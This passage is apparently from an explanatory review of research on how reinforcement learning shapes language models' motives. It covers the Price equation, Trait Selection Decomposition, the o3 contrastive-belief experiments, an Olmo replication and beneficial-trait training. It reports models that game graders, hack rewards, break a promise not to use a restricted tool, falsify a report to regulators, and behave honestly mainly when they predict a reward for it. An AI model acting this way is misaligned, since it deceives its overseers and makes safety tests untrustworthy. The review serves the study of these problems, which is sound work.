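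They tested the formula on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions in which the user suggested an answer, and was rewarded only for correct answers. In different runs, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question. They measured sycophancy by how far changing the suggestion moved the model's answers towards it, using 512 other questions with wrong suggestions. The sum of the covariances from all the updates closely matched the total change in sycophancy.

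This accuracy does not show that the formula can forecast a change, because its weights compare the model before an update with the model after it. To forecast with the formula, a researcher would have to know those weights before the update happened, and someone who already has both models could just measure the trait in each. The formula explains how a change came about, and it holds for any reweighting. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* describes the same formula as accounting, not an independent law of change. In the experiment on internal traits, Soubki and colleagues also made the transmission term vanish by training only the layers above the one where they measured the trait, so it remains unclear how large that term is in ordinary training.

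The formula was already well known in biology. George Price published it in 1970 to track a trait's average across generations. *Physics of RL* remarks that its own equations look like replicator dynamics with some extra parts. These links to evolution may seem odd, since this line of research began as an alternative to arguing from evolution.

But Pope's complaint was about carrying outcomes over from one process to another, such as people's indifference to spreading their genes. The Price equation carries no such observation with it. Every quantity in it comes from the network under study, and it would hold if biology had never existed. For the same reason, its success lends no support to Yudkowsky's forecasts. Sharing an equation with evolution doesn't mean sharing its results, and the extra factor of p(1 − p) in the policy gradient is an example of how the two can differ even when the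 mathematics looks alike. (Soubki and colleagues' own example from nature is a little awkward. They cite the half-metre tail of the male long-tailed widowbird as a trait that accompanies success without causing it, yet males whose tails a researcher had lengthened with glue won more mates.)

### Trait Selection Decomposition

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a more ambitious framework called Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD). TSD quantifies the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning, so that people who disagree about where training leads can compare their arguments against measurements. Van der Weij and colleagues report verifying the framework empirically across several training pipelines and models.

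*Physics of RL* predicts that training on a wider variety of tasks favours reward-seeking, and measurements like these could also help test that. Researchers could train two copies of a model for the same number of steps, one on ten kinds of task and the other on a hundred, and see which seeks reward more. The number of steps has to be the same because adding environments usually means more training too.

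TSD is meant to identify which pressure is making a bad trait spread, so that developers can remove that pressure. A developer who learns that a model cheats more because cheating earned reward directly should repair the grader. If cheating spread from one environment to the rest, repairing that one environment might be enough. Measurements taken halfway through a run are still useful because the developer can change the rest of the run. Forecasting a goal before the run begins is harder, since the pressures depend on the model's behaviour, which changes as it learns.

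### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

These equations don't show whether real training produces reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is difficult to observe because a model that does what its grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Researchers could test whether an agent pursued the coin or the wall by moving the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two motives in language models by changing what the model believed its grader rewarded and its developers intended.

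Capable models may disbelieve a prompt that describes the grader's wishes, or recognize it as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, all written as though some claim were true. The documents described what each party preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so that the model would have no behaviour to imitate.

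Early attempts with one party at a time failed. A model that learned that graders like a certain style might adopt it because it inferred that users like it too. So the researchers put two parties in conflict, using two copies of the same model. In the documents for the first copy, the grader preferred a feature and the users preferred its opposite. The documents for the second copy swapped these preferences. If the first copy shows the feature more often than the second, the model favors the grader's preferences over the users'. The features were matters of taste in programming, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which served as a control because models should have little reason to care about it.

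To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party every time. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, or get high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller increase in a similar experiment with another model, Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already judged that Kimi had learned to hack less thoroughly.

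The main experiment used checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more on average than earlier ones did, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the models' tendency to favor one over the other changed comparatively little or not at all, so they had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

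After studying quotation marks, Højmark and colleagues studied honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. Each cell gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
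| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished about doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The late checkpoint often stated the choice explicitly in its reasoning. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to regulators.

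A model that keeps its promises 91% of the time when it predicts that honesty will be rewarded would pass many safety tests. If a test looks like a graded exercise, the model could therefore pass only because it predicts a reward for honesty. Training might not help much, since penalizing dishonesty in one setting could just teach the model that that setting's grader penalizes it.

### How much the o3 result shows

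The result is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can change what a language model pursues, not just how well it pursues it. It is also closer to a measurement of a learned goal than a count of bad answers would be, because it shows how behaviour changes when the supposed target moves. Researchers ran similar tests on game-playing agents by moving the cheese or coin that the agents had been trained to reach. With a language model, they can move the target by editing the model's beliefs.

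The method has weaknesses. Documents about honesty seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since both versions of the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises than it did before fine-tuning. The late checkpoint still broke promises at close to its original rate when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. On some tasks, the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some other difference between the sets of documents favoured one party, and they limit their claims to the kinds of tasks tested. A model might think about graders while coding and about users' happiness while chatting.

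The test also doesn't show why a model wants to please its grader. A model would side with the grader if it valued approval for its own sake, or if it wanted to avoid modification until it could pursue another goal. Only a model with the second motive would be a schemer in Carlsmith's sense, so the o3 result neither confirms nor refutes Belrose and Pope's 0.1% forecast.

The comparison between checkpoints also doesn't test the prediction about variety. The late checkpoint had more reinforcement learning than the early one, but nobody trained a matching copy of o3 on a narrower range of tasks. We would expect reward-seeking to increase over time if it had any reward advantage at all. Højmark and colleagues do think that variety is part of the explanation, because tracking the grader scores well on almost every task.

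Production models also show signs of attending to graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that this awareness grew over training. Suppressing the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that thinking about the grader had helped it earn reward. But a model can be aware of a grader without siding with it. The early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in a similar share of transcripts, 30% to 32%, but behaved very differently in the promise test.

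### An attempt to repeat it on Olmo

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to use the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the score. The effect did not appear. vigji did this as a course project and has published the code, documents and all the results, so others can look for the reason.

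The Olmo result doesn't refute the o3 result, which came from a different model and training run, but it counts against any simple claim that RLVR makes models seek reward. The toy models are compatible with the Olmo result, because reward-seeking could have been too rare in Olmo before reinforcement learning, the tasks could have been too uniform, or honest work could have scored just as well. But these are explanations after the fact. To predict the result, someone would have had to measure those quantities in Olmo before reinforcement learning and conclude that the training wouldn't make it seek reward.

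RLVR did affect a related trait in the Olmo family. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* tracks how often the models say that they are being evaluated. The rate was about 1% during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning raised it substantially, training on pairs of better and worse answers made it collapse, and RLVR raised it again. Two 32-billion-parameter versions, identical except that one had about three more weeks of RLVR, differ roughly twofold in how often they mention evaluation. The trait's history would have been hard to guess from its rate at any one stage, since training on answer pairs almost erased the increase from supervised fine-tuning.

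### Rewarding good traits

OpenAI has also tested whether reinforcement learning can spread traits that developers want. Its researchers wrote realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education, and rewarded models for truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They then tested the models on more than 50 separate benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behaviour. The trained model did better on over 80% of them than a model that had received the same amount of computation.

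Under the behavioural selection model, traits spread when they earn reward, so improvement on the training situations was expected. The improvement in other situations is more informative. It looks like the reverse of emergent misalignment, with narrow training strengthening a generally good character instead of a bad one.

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated OpenAI's experiment with their own data, since OpenAI's environments and training data are not public. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. The model improved in fields it hadn't trained on and on general alignment benchmarks, and became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. Two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small, improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data weren't good enough to teach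 these newer models much, and that the models had less room to improve.

However, benchmarks can't show why a model behaves well. A reward-seeker will be honest when a situation obviously tests honesty and an honest answer earns reward. A model could do better on 50 benchmarks by getting better at recognizing what such benchmarks reward. Applying Højmark and colleagues' test to a model with this training would help, because a model that had come to value honesty should stay honest after learning that its grader prefers something else.

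Developers also try to influence motives through inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits or requests cheating that a model might otherwise do on its own initiative. If the model then cheats, training should reinforce following instructions rather than a desire for reward. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, thinks that nobody can yet predict whether this will work as intended. Training might still reinforce reward-seeking, but tie it to the kind of environment in which the prompt appeared.

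Removing a model's knowledge of graders could also backfire, though Puria presents this as a possibility and not the most likely outcome. Models tend to follow automatic graders literally but try harder to work out what people actually mean. They can keep these habits separate only if they can tell automatic grading from human judgement. A model that knew less about graders might still learn literal compliance, because that would still earn reward, and then comply literally with people too. Puria objects to removing general knowledge about graders, but removing knowledge of specific tests seems safer.
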